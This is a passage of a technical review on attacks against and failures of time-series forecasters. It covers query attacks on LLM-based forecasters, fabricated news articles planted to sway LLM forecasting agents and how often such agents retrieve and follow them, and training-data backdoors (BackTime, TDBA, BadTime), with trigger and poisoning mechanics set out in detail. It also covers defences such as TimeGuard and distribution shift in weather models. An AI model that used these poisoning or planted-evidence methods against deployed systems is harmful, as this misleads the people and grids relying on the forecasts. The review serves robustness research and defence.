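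Local offsets mostly failed. Only 10 of 40 combinations of model, attack and position had a positive score, and 8 of those came from PGD on TimesFM and Moirai. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' reliance on surrounding context makes it hard to change one part of a forecast without disturbing the rest.

The negative scores cast doubt on that conclusion. SimBA rejects any change that worsens its objective, so it should never leave the forecast much further from the target than it started. If SimBA minimised squared error while the score used absolute error, a constant offset over a quarter of the horizon could produce a score as low as −1. The reported scores for UniTS in those cases were −5.07 and −4.61, so something in the experiment evidently did not work as described. An attacker can always score 0 by leaving the input unchanged, so a large negative score indicates that the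 search failed and is weak evidence about the model's defences.

### Position, context length and size

Zhang and colleagues ranked the gradients of individual readings and found that those closest to the forecast were usually the most sensitive. Moirai was a partial exception, with sensitive points at particular positions throughout the window, perhaps because it processes the series in patches.

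Longer windows made forecasts more accurate on clean data and less accurate under attack. When PGD could alter half of the readings, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps increased the error more than sevenfold. But the longer window also let PGD alter 256 readings instead of 64, which alone would quadruple the attack's effect on a linear forecaster whose weights stayed the same size. The experiment therefore combines the effect of a longer window with the effect of altering more readings. A test that fixed the number of altered readings would separate them.

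Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, except that the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to the larger version's poor forecasts on clean data, which make any given increase in error smaller in relative terms. Size had no consistent effect under SimBA. If larger models were inherently more fragile, they should also be more vulnerable to SimBA, so the PGD trend may partly reflect how easily PGD can follow different models' gradients.

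In a December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues added that perturbations computed for one model transfer poorly to others. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore gain little from computing perturbations on a different pretrained forecaster.

Newer versions have been studied less, but the weakness of TimesFM seems to have persisted. *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing* (Achar, 2026) attacked TimesFM 2.5 on four channels of electricity data and then repaired its forecasts by editing one layer. The repair cut the squared error under PGD by a factor of 96 to 860, or about 10 to 29 after taking the square root. This is of the same order as the older version's RED of 27 on electricity data. Accuracy on clean data also does not guarantee robustness to accidental errors. When *TS-Fault* (2026) simulated sensor faults, TimesFM, Chronos and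 Moirai had the three worst robustness ratios of 21 models.

### Language models that read numbers

A general language model can also forecast a series if it receives the numbers as text. LLMTime rescales the readings, writes them as digits separated by commas, and prompts a model such as GPT-4 to continue the list. Time-LLM instead trains a small converter that turns patches of the series into representations a frozen language model can process. TimeGPT, despite its name, was trained on time series, not text.

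Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked all three through queries. They ran LLMTime with four language models, which made six forecasters in total, and used five data sets with 96 past readings and a horizon of 48. The attacker's target Y is random noise with the same mean and spread as the input. To estimate a direction, the attacker adds a small random signal θ to the window x and measures how the distance L to the target changes:

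g = [L(Y, f(x + θ)) − L(Y, f(x))] / θ

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The limit ε is 2% of the data set's mean, so if the data set averages 50 kWh, the attack can change each value by up to 1 kWh.

As printed, this is a very weak search. The numerator is a single number, while the division by θ is done separately for each reading, so the signs of g either all match those of θ or are all opposite. The attacker therefore tests one random pattern of ups and downs and uses either it or its mirror image, out of 2⁹⁶ possible patterns. In the earlier linear example with 100 readings, the best pattern moved the forecast by 5. The better of a random pattern and its mirror image would move it by about 0.4 on average. The printed rule also adds the gradient where it should subtract it, which would move the forecast away from the target. If the experiments followed the formula, an attacker who tested more patterns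 could do much more harm.

The attack was still worse than random noise of the same intensity in 56 of 60 comparisons across the six forecasters. The median increase in mean squared error was about 18% under attack and 5% under noise. These results show the range:

| Forecaster and data | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
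| LLMTime with Mistral, Istanbul traffic | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, Istanbul traffic | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| Time-LLM, first transformer data set | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

A budget of 2% of the mean is large for exchange rates, which rarely move that far in a day. A sensible forecast starts from the latest rate, so falsifying that rate by 2% will shift the forecast by about as much. The traffic results are more informative, because the attack raised GPT-4's error by 76% and noise raised it by only 10%.

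Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than conventional ones. The squared error of the two conventional networks they tested did rise less, by a median of about 8%. But TimeGPT's error rose by less than 2% on two of the five data sets, so the difference is not uniform.

### Planted news

Language models also forecast events, such as elections or share prices, by searching the news and reasoning about what they find. An attacker could influence such a forecast by publishing a false article, without access to numerical data and perhaps without querying the model. No perturbation budget applies here, because the attacker adds new evidence instead of slightly altering existing evidence.

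*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether fabricated news articles could change forecasts on 500 questions with known outcomes. The forecasters used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and searched 17.4 million news articles. One fabricated article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% mark, and five moved 69% to 73% when the attacker always argued against the model's original forecast. Some forecasts would have flipped without the attack. Rerunning one forecaster with a different random seed flipped 12% of its forecasts, and adding five balanced articles flipped 17% to 32%, depending on the forecaster and the direction.

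Attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made almost no difference. Stricter filtering for relevance made the forecaster more vulnerable, because the filter removed genuine articles faster than fabricated ones, which the attacker had written to suit the question. But these forecasters were poor to begin with, and all of them scored worse than a constant prediction of 15%, the average frequency of "yes".

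Larger models have this weakness too. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about stocks, and four of the five on 308 prediction-market questions. When they showed a model one fabricated article, 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had opposed the article switched to its side. The stock figure pools three of the models, and the other two gave 75% and 97%. Rerunning the stock forecasts without the article reversed 17% of them.

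Genuine articles placed in the same position changed the decision in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for fabricated ones, so most of the effect came from what the fabricated articles claimed. The models had little means of checking those claims. When asked whether single passages were fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones but also 46% of the genuine ones.

A planted article has no effect unless the system finds it. A forecaster that searched once found the article in 2% to 15% of runs on the stock questions, depending on the search method. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading commercial systems from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster combines ten agents that search separately, and xAI's Grok system averages eight forecasts. The rebuilt versions found the article in 88% and 90% of runs, respectively, on a subset of the stock questions. Searching widely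 helps such systems forecast well, but it also makes them likely to find planted articles.

With the systems doing their own searching, the share of opposing forecasts that switched sides was:

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 46% | 57% |

The rebuilt systems probably found planted articles more often than they would have on the open web, because they searched a fixed archive of only a few thousand passages, where each planted article had less competition. But a larger archive does not reliably protect a system, since Lu and Zhang's much simpler forecasters retrieved 84% of planted articles from a far larger collection. Fabricated news can mislead trading systems in a similar way. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), it succeeded 62% of the time on average over 10,000 simulated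 decisions.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of an attack. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, attacked forecasts were right more often when the attacker's chosen direction was correct and less often when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. Direction also mattered in Lu and Zhang's experiments, where most questions resolved to "no". Five articles arguing for "yes" raised one forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.250 to 0.451. Five arguing for "no" lowered it to 0.217, so the manipulated forecaster scored better than the unmanipulated one.

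## Poisoned training data and backdoors

The attacks described so far change the inputs to a trained forecaster. An attacker who can alter the training data can also make the forecaster learn a false rule and then exploit it after deployment.

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training pictures and changes their labels. Forecasting has no separate labels to change, because the correct answer for each training window is the next stretch of the same series. The attacker instead writes a short trigger into the series, followed immediately by a false future, the target pattern. When engineers slide a window along the series to create training examples, some examples have the trigger at the end of the input and the target pattern at the start of the values to be predicted. Ordinary training then teaches the forecaster to predict the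 target pattern after the trigger.

After deployment, the attacker writes the trigger into the live readings and the forecaster predicts the pattern, which could be a false traffic jam or a demand curve that raises a power grid's operating costs. The attacker needs access to the data both during training and after deployment, but the live attack doesn't require weights, gradients or queries. Forecasts look normal without the trigger, so testing on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

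### How BackTime poisons a series

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on forecasters that read several series, or channels, at once. One of its data sets, PEMS03, records traffic at 358 road sensors in California every five minutes. The forecaster reads 12 steps (one hour) and predicts the next 12. The trigger is 4 steps long and the pattern is 7.

Let b be the last genuine reading before the trigger. For a chosen time t, the attacker overwrites 11 readings:

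x(t−4), …, x(t−1) become b + g₁, …, b + g₄

x(t), …, x(t+6) become b + p₁, …, b + p₇

The trigger g can deviate by at most 0.2 standard deviations of the training data in either direction, and the pattern p by at most 0.4. If the standard deviation is 100 vehicles and b is 200, the false record stays between 180 and 220 during the trigger and between 160 and 240 during the pattern. It might read 190, 210, 185, 215, then climb to 240 and return to 200.

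These limits apply to the distance from b, not the distance from the readings that the attacker overwrites. If traffic really rose from 200 to 300 during those 55 minutes, the poisoned record can be wrong by a standard deviation or more.

Lin and colleagues choose which times to poison by training a forecaster on clean data and picking the times at which its error is largest. They based this rule on an experiment in which they sorted the times in PEMS03 into ten groups by clean error and poisoned one group at a time with a fixed trigger. Groups with worse clean forecasts were more susceptible to the attack, probably because the history is less predictive at those times, so the trigger can influence the forecast more. The rule probably also favours moments when traffic changed abruptly, which would make the false readings differ more from the true ones.

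A graph neural network, which passes information between related channels, then generates the triggers. The attack decides which channels are related by summarising each one with its 200 lowest-frequency components, passing the summaries through a small network and comparing the results. The idea is that a trigger that works on one road should also work on a road with similar traffic. The generator reads the six values before the trigger in each attacked channel and outputs the four trigger values. It uses only past readings because someone attacking a live system has to write the trigger as the data arrive.

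Left to itself, the generator produced large triggers, which forecasters learn more easily. Lin and colleagues therefore pass its raw output ĝ through a function that cannot exceed the limit Δ:

g = Δ · tanh(ĝ)

They also penalise triggers whose values don't add up to roughly zero. This pushes the trigger to alternate above and below b, like ordinary noise.

### Two levels of optimisation

A good trigger is one that a forecaster will obey after training on the poisoned data. The attacker's problem therefore contains the victim's training problem:

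minimise over g the sum of β(t) · L(f(x; θ*), y), where θ* are the weights that training on the poisoned series produces

Here x and y are the input and outcome of the poisoned window at time t, and β(t) is a weight. Solving the problem exactly would mean training a new forecaster for every candidate trigger, so Lin and colleagues use their own surrogate forecaster instead. They first train it alone until it forecasts reasonably well. In each later round, they update it on the poisoned data, then hold it fixed and adjust the generator so that the surrogate's forecasts move closer to the pattern.

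The weight β(t) accounts for overlapping windows. A training example spans 24 steps, so a poisoned stretch of 11 steps falls wholly or partly into 34 examples. In many of them, the trigger is incomplete or lies partly in the outcome instead of the input. Lin and colleagues give weight only to examples whose input contains the whole trigger, and they set that weight to the share of the pattern that lies in the outcome. Seven examples get weights of 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7, and the other 27 get none. Lin and colleagues use these weights only to design the trigger, and the victim trains on all 34 examples.

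By default, the attack poisons 3% of the times and 30% of the channels. The 3% appears to count only starting points, and the attack overwrites 11 steps for each one. If the poisoned stretches didn't overlap, they would cover a third of the record in the attacked channels, or about 10% of all readings. Hard-to-predict times tend to come in runs, so the real share is probably lower, but it is still likely to be well above what a reader would expect from the 3% figure. The attack still worked with half as many starting points.

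### How closely the forecasts follow the pattern

The pattern error is the mean absolute error between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so an attacker wants it to be low. These are averages over three networks, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer, with a pattern that rises and falls back:

| Data | Clean training | Random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 traffic | 35.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
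| PEMS04 traffic | 46.8 | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| PEMS08 traffic | 40.7 | 34.7 | 21.5 |
| Weather | 94.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| Electricity transformers | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the poisoned networks matched the pattern about as accurately as they forecast real traffic. Their error on real traffic was 18.2, about 5% higher than the 17.3 of networks trained on clean data.

Much of the effect doesn't depend on optimising the trigger. A fixed random trigger at randomly chosen times achieved three quarters of the reduction on PEMS03. On PEMS04 it beat BackTime on FEDformer, 16.7 to 25.9, even though BackTime's triggers had been optimised using FEDformer as the surrogate. BackTime's triggers did transfer to the other two networks, so an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture.

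The clean-training figures come from inputs without a trigger. A better control would run a cleanly trained network on the triggered inputs. The trigger holds the last four readings close to b, where the pattern also begins, and this alone may move that network's forecast towards the pattern.

Some forecasters are much more susceptible than others. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on eight forecasters using the PEMS03 dataset. The pattern error ranged from 3.2 for SOFTS, a simple feed-forward design, to 22.7 for TimesNet. Two versions of AutoTimes, which is built on a language model, each had a pattern error of 6.2.

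To test whether the poison was noticeable, Lin and colleagues ran two general anomaly detectors on the poisoned training data. The detectors' AUC was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This is weak evidence of stealth, because the poison repeats similar shapes hundreds of times in the same channels, a regularity that a general detector may not test for.

### Delayed effects and longer horizons

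BackTime's pattern begins as soon as the trigger ends, and at the same moment in every attacked channel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, removed these restrictions with an attack called TDBA. In their example, an attacker wants false congestion to appear on a main road after an hour and on its side roads after half an hour, so that drivers have no detour.

TDBA sets a separate delay Δ for each channel and tells the trigger generator about it through a bell-shaped curve over the forecast steps d:

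A(d) ∝ exp(−(d − Δ)² / 2σ²)

The curve peaks at the step where the pattern should begin. Because the curve is smooth, the generator can learn by gradient descent, and the resulting trigger encodes the delay. The optimisation gives less weight to long delays because they are harder to learn. Liu and colleagues report that, on five data sets, their method controlled the attacked steps more closely than earlier methods did, with similar or lower error at the other steps.

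One version of TDBA generates the trigger by forecasting backwards from the poisoned future, which includes genuine readings around the pattern. During a live attack, those readings don't exist yet, so the attacker would have to use forecasts instead.

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks much longer forecasts, of up to 720 steps. A brief trigger has little influence hundreds of steps ahead, so BadTime divides it among the channels that most affect the target channel and places each piece at the time lag where its influence peaks. By default, it poisons 10% of training windows, including some whose outcomes already resemble the target pattern and some whose outcomes are very different. This contrast helps the model associate the pattern with the trigger rather than the rest of the input. A separate term in the training loss for the poisoned windows lets the attacker increase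 their influence even when they are only 1% of the data.

Xiang and colleagues report 57% lower error on the target channels than BackTime, with less than a 1% change in clean error. But their attacker has far more control:

| | BackTime | TDBA | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker runs the training | No | No | Yes |
| Attacker knows the architecture | No | No | Yes |
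| Start of the pattern | Right after the trigger | After a chosen delay | Start of the forecast |
| Longest horizon attacked | 12 steps | 12 steps | 720 steps |

BackTime and TDBA suit an attacker who publishes or supplies a data set. BadTime assumes that the victim sends data and a model design to an outside training service that the attacker controls. All three require someone to insert the trigger into the live input, for example by tampering with a few sensors.

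BackTime can run at horizons longer than 12 steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on PEMS03 at up to 48 steps, where it was much weaker, with pattern errors above 30. In TDBA's road example, a 12-step forecast at five-minute intervals would end after an hour, just when the congestion on the main road is supposed to begin.

Of the defences Xiang and colleagues tried, only fine-tuning on half of the training data removed BadTime's backdoor almost entirely. A victim who outsourced the training would normally still have the original data and could use this defence, but would have to do some of the computing they had paid someone else to do.

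### Reading the two error figures

Studies of backdoors report clean error and pattern error, which is the gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern. Attackers and defenders both want clean error to be low, but only the attacker wants low pattern error, while the defender wants it high. Suppose the true outcome is 100 vehicles and the attacker's pattern is 140. A backdoored model that predicts 138 has a pattern error of 2. If a defence restores an accurate forecast of 100, the pattern error rises to 40.

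A forecast of 300 would have a pattern error of 160, which looks like an even better defence. A method can therefore appear to work by making the model worse overall. Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect on TimesNet with PEMS03, raising the pattern error by 4%, from 22.7 to 23.5, and the clean error by 18%, from 19.5 to 23.0.

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two figures into one score. With P and C for the pattern and clean errors after the defence, and P₀ and C₀ for the errors before it, the score is

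½ · [1 + max(0, 1 − P₀/P) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C)]

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Fine-tuning on TimesNet scores 0.44, so the penalty for lost accuracy works as intended. But the score doesn't identify a model that forecasts well on clean inputs and wildly on triggered ones. Identifying one would require a third figure, the error against the true outcome when the trigger is present, which the paper's tables do not include.

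### Why thirteen borrowed defences did poorly

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting. Under BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM, a selection of them gave these results:

| Defence | Clean error | Pattern error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering by internal features (Spectral) | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Unlearning low-loss windows (ABL) | 18.8 | 14.5 |
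| Fine-tuning on clean data | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Defensive backdoor (PDB) | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Three of the methods try to remove poisoned examples before training. They evaluate each window as a whole, but about 250 of the 358 channels in a poisoned PEMS03 window are clean, which hides the signs of tampering in the rest. A method that tries to reconstruct the trigger has the same difficulty, because it searches across all channels at once. The three removal methods also require classes, which forecasting lacks, so the team substituted groups found by a clustering algorithm. This adaptation may account for some of the failure.

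ABL and a related method, ESTI, use the training loss to identify poisoned examples. A classification model often learns these examples unusually fast, so a very low loss early in training is suspicious. In the forecasting test, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few rounds of training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that predicting continuous values and using overlapping windows both make the two harder to distinguish.

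Defenses that retrain the model helped somewhat, but they need data that someone has verified as clean. Fine-tuning used 5% of the training windows as its clean data. In PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor whose effect they can reverse, then applies its trigger to every input to override the attacker's. The adapted version was designed for a defender who knew the length of the attacker's trigger, and it did much worse without this knowledge.

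The remaining three defences look for triggers in live inputs by altering the input or the network and measuring how the forecast responds. Against BackTime on PEMS03, their AUCs were 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing. They also took 4 to 111 times as long as forecasting alone.

Although the averages hide it, one of these detectors, IBD-PSC, had an AUC of 0.05 on the weather data with SimpleTM and a random trigger. It separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, so swapping them would have given an AUC of 0.95. A defender couldn't rely on swapping the labels, because the same detector was slightly better than chance on TimesNet, with an AUC of 0.57.

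### TimeGuard's channel-by-channel training

TimeGuard, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues developed in response, decides separately for every channel of every window whether to learn from it. The training loss is

L = Σ m(t,c) · ℓ(t,c) / Σ m(t,c)

where ℓ(t,c) is the forecasting error for channel c in window t, and m(t,c) is 1 if that pair is in a pool of reliable data and 0 otherwise. If 107 channels of a window are suspect, the model can still learn to forecast the other 251. It continues to receive the triggers as input, but training no longer rewards it for producing the pattern.

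A window must pass two filters to enter the initial pool. The first uses a separate network trained to predict the past from the future, and keeps the 20% of windows in each channel with the lowest error. Poisoned windows should have higher error because the attack makes the pattern predictable from the trigger, but doesn't necessarily make the trigger predictable from the pattern. The second filter compares each window with its 20 or 32 most similar neighbours and keeps the 20% that resemble their neighbours least, because poisoned windows share a pattern and tend to look alike.

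After ten rounds of training on this pool, TimeGuard gradually enlarges it from 20% to 50% of the windows in each channel. At the end of training, for instance, it may take the 75% of windows least like the rejected ones and keep the two thirds of them with the lowest loss.

A theoretical argument supports the use of similarity. Nguyen and colleagues replace the forecaster with a simple method that averages training outcomes, giving more weight to similar inputs. They prove that its pattern error is at most

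N_b · M · ε / (N_p · e^(−γσ²)) + K·σ

Here N_p and N_b are the numbers of poisoned and other windows, ε is the similarity between the triggered input and the closest of the other windows, σ is the typical distance from the triggered input to the poisoned windows, and M, K and γ are constants. The bound falls as σ falls, so poisoned windows clustered tightly around the triggered input help the attacker. But an upper bound doesn't prove that a successful attack must produce such clusters.

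On PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the pattern error under BackTime from 14.2 to 39.3, while the clean error rose from 17.6 to 18.0. The new pattern error is close to the 35.6 that Lin and colleagues measured for cleanly trained networks. With TimeGuard, the pattern error was between 32 and 41 for all eight forecasters, however closely each had followed the pattern before. Both results suggest that the defence largely removed this backdoor.

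Results for the fixed random trigger look better but are harder to interpret. The average pattern error rose from 17.8 to 104.7 and exceeded 200 for some forecasters. Accurate forecasts of the same traffic are unlikely to be that far from the pattern, so the triggered forecasts were probably badly wrong in some other way. That would still be a success for an attacker who only wanted to spoil the forecast.

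TimeGuard did less well on the electricity transformer data. Under BackTime, the pattern error rose from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as with PDB, and the clean error rose by 14%, although the paper's abstract reports a loss of accuracy within 5%. On a larger traffic data set with 2,352 channels, training took 3.5 times as long as without a defence, and SimpleTM's clean error rose by 22%. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, the defence raised clean error by only 2%, so an operator who suspects poisoning could use it with little loss of accuracy.

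When TimeGuard evaluated whole windows instead of single channels, the pattern error under BackTime was 14.9, almost as low as with no defence. Selecting later windows by loss alone gave an error of 22.9. With both initial filters removed, the error was still 38.6, so the filters contribute little against this attack, although Nguyen and colleagues call them critical.

### Attacks that TimeGuard has not faced

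Nguyen and colleagues also modified BackTime to evade their defence, TimeGuard, by making triggers easier to reconstruct from the pattern and poisoned windows less alike. This weakened TimeGuard, whose pattern error fell from 39.3 to 30.6 and was only 22.4 for SimpleTM. The modified attack targeted only the similarity and reconstruction signals, so an attacker who simulated the full training procedure might do better.

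The TimeGuard paper does not test the defense against TDBA, which could be harder to filter. When TimeGuard compares windows, it gives the most weight to the steps around the boundary between input and outcome. A step five places from the boundary gets about 4% of the maximum weight, so a pattern that starts that far into the outcome would add little to the similarity between poisoned windows. The trigger would still lie next to the boundary, but it is unclear whether that would be enough for TimeGuard to filter them out.

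The tests of TimeGuard covered only part of the BadTime attack. The researchers generated a BadTime trigger, inserted it into PEMS03 and trained the forecasters themselves, with and without TimeGuard. The defence raised the pattern error from 20.9 to 38.1, but this set-up leaves out the attacker's control of training. When an attacker runs the training, the victim cannot use TimeGuard, because it works by changing how the model trains. None of the tests went beyond 48 steps, a fifteenth of BadTime's longest horizon.

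## When the world changes after training

Distribution shift can take several forms, even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a forecaster was trained on one customer's hourly demand, which averaged 50 kWh with a standard deviation of 5 kWh.

The level or spread of electricity use may change. For example, after opening a workshop, the customer may average 70 kWh instead of 50, or still average 50 but with a standard deviation of 15.

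The relation between past and future readings may change. In the training data, departures from the average of 50 halved every hour, so a reading of 60 was followed by about 55 an hour later. The customer then installs equipment that runs for longer, and a reading of 60 is now followed by another 60, but the forecaster still predicts 55.

Demand may also go beyond the range of the training data. For example, the highest reading in that data might be 80 kWh, and a cold snap might take demand to 95 kWh. Training did not test how the network responds to values that high.

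A new level shows up in the inputs once enough readings have arrived. A reading of 95 is also obvious once it has happened, but while it is still in the forecast horizon, the input window may look ordinary. A changed relation is the hardest to notice because it shows only when outcomes are compared with forecasts. If the forecaster uses past demand as input, those outcomes soon become inputs, and the longer runs of high demand will eventually make the windows look different. If it predicts demand from temperature alone, its inputs may never look unusual.

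The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed both the level of electricity demand and its relation to the hour and day of the week. Offices, schools and many factories closed, demand fell in many countries, and the morning rise came later. On the first day, the input to a forecaster with a 168-hour window was still an ordinary week, with no sign of the change. A week later, the window contained only lockdown readings, which reflected the lower level. But a forecaster trained on data with a weekday peak at 8 a.m. could still predict one, because the hour and day-of-week inputs were the same as before, although the demand pattern associated with them had changed.

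### Instance normalisation

Many forecasters have a built-in remedy for changes in level and spread. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (2022), proposed rescaling each window by its own statistics and undoing this at the end:

x̃ = (x − μ)/σ

ŷ = σ · f(x̃) + μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the window. If they are 50 and 5, a last reading of 60 enters the network as 2. If the network returns 1 for the next hour, the forecast is 55. After the workshop opens, the window has a mean of 70 and a last reading of 80. That reading also enters as 2, and the forecast is 75. In general, multiplying every reading by a positive number a and adding b does the same to the forecast.

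This property also guarantees that the rescaling attack on state-space forecasters works on any forecaster of this kind, whatever the network has learned.

Normalisation cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. If an input of 60 starts to lead to an output of 60, the network still receives a normalised value of 2 and returns 1. Normalisation also discards information that may matter. A solar farm with a capacity of 100 kW may produce 30, 40 and 50 kW in successive hours, or 80, 90 and 100. The two windows are identical after normalisation, but only the first can keep rising. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that subtracting one number and dividing by another cannot change the shape of a distribution, whatever the two numbers are.

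As with DeepAR's scaling, a single bad reading can distort the whole window. In a window of 100 readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a spike of 20 to one reading moves the mean by 20/100 = 0.2. The variance rises from 1 to about 1 + 20²/100 − 0.2² = 4.96, so the standard deviation becomes 2.2. An ordinary swing of 1 now enters the network as 0.45, which makes the window nearly flat except for the spike.

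In a linear network, the final multiplication by σ undoes this flattening. The forecast is then W(x − μ) + μ + σ·b, where W holds the weights and b is the network's constant term, so the inflated spread affects the forecast only through the term σ·b. In a nonlinear network, the division by σ and the later multiplication don't cancel.

### Gains and losses from normalising

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained the same transformer with different kinds of normalisation and tested it on customers and dates that it had not seen. These are the mean squared errors for a one-week window and a one-day horizon:

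| Data | One mean and spread for all series | Each window's own | Each window's own, with training loss in normalised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

The electricity customers differ greatly in size, so a shared mean and spread suits few of them. Measuring the training loss in normalised units helped further, perhaps because small customers then count as much as large ones. The traffic series were already alike, and normalising them made the windows less similar and the forecasts 12% worse. The original method also has a learned scale and offset, which Kim and colleagues expected to help with shifts between the window and the horizon, but removing them made almost no difference. Berthelier and colleagues found that real series seldom have the constant shift that such parameters could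 learn.

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, got the opposite result on electricity data. Adding instance normalisation to a simple linear forecaster, with a window of 336 readings and a horizon of 96, raised the mean squared error from 13.3 to 104.0. The mean absolute error only doubled, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a few very large errors must account for most of the increase. Normalising with the median and the typical distance from it, which one spike barely affects, brought the squared error down to 12.9.

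Fu and Yang blame extreme outliers, citing a ratio of the standard deviation to the median distance that averaged about 500 million on this data set. But the median distance is zero whenever more than half of the readings in a window are identical, so a ratio this large probably reflects flat stretches, such as days when a customer used no power. Their forecaster is also linear, so the flattening in the spike example can't be the cause.

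They also tried choosing the method by data set, which failed badly. Their rule applies ordinary normalisation to series with frequent structural changes and the median version to stable ones. The electricity data had the highest possible score for structural change, so the rule picked ordinary normalisation, which had already failed there. The median version doesn't solve the problem of a moving level either. On exchange rates 720 steps ahead, ordinary normalisation raised the error from 0.35 to 0.84, and the median version raised it to 0.80.

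### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models face the third kind of shift when a storm or heat wave exceeds everything in the historical record. The cleanest way to test this is to remove strong events from the training data and check whether the model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with Nvidia's original FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025).

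Stronger cyclones have lower central air pressure, so the team deleted every training state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They trained five networks on the remaining data, five on the full data, and five on a set that kept the strong storms but had the same number of states deleted at random. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

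Networks trained on strong storms forecast the deepening fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from networks trained without them, the deepening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the starting state already contained a storm beyond the threshold, these networks forecast that it would weaken. Deleting training states at random did not cause this failure, so the smaller data set was not the reason. All three groups of networks did equally well on global weather and cyclone tracks, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the failure.

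The reduced training set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as 980 hPa, but temperature contrasts drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped more. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast intensification there, and on 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness, but they tested only this model because each network took a week to train on four processors.

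Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer, probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. In 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN, a successor to GenCast, assigned higher probability to the observed positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms the team could score. Tracks depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

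This weakness may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. Both AI models learned first from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather, which underestimates cyclone winds. Developers then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but the forecast intensities stayed close to ERA5's.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Cyclones are few, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger test from local weather extremes. For every land grid cell and calendar month, the records are the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Many of these cases come from neighbouring cells in the same event.

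Over all days, three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, mostly had lower errors than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. But on record-breaking days, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if a soft cap held their forecasts near the most extreme value in their training data.

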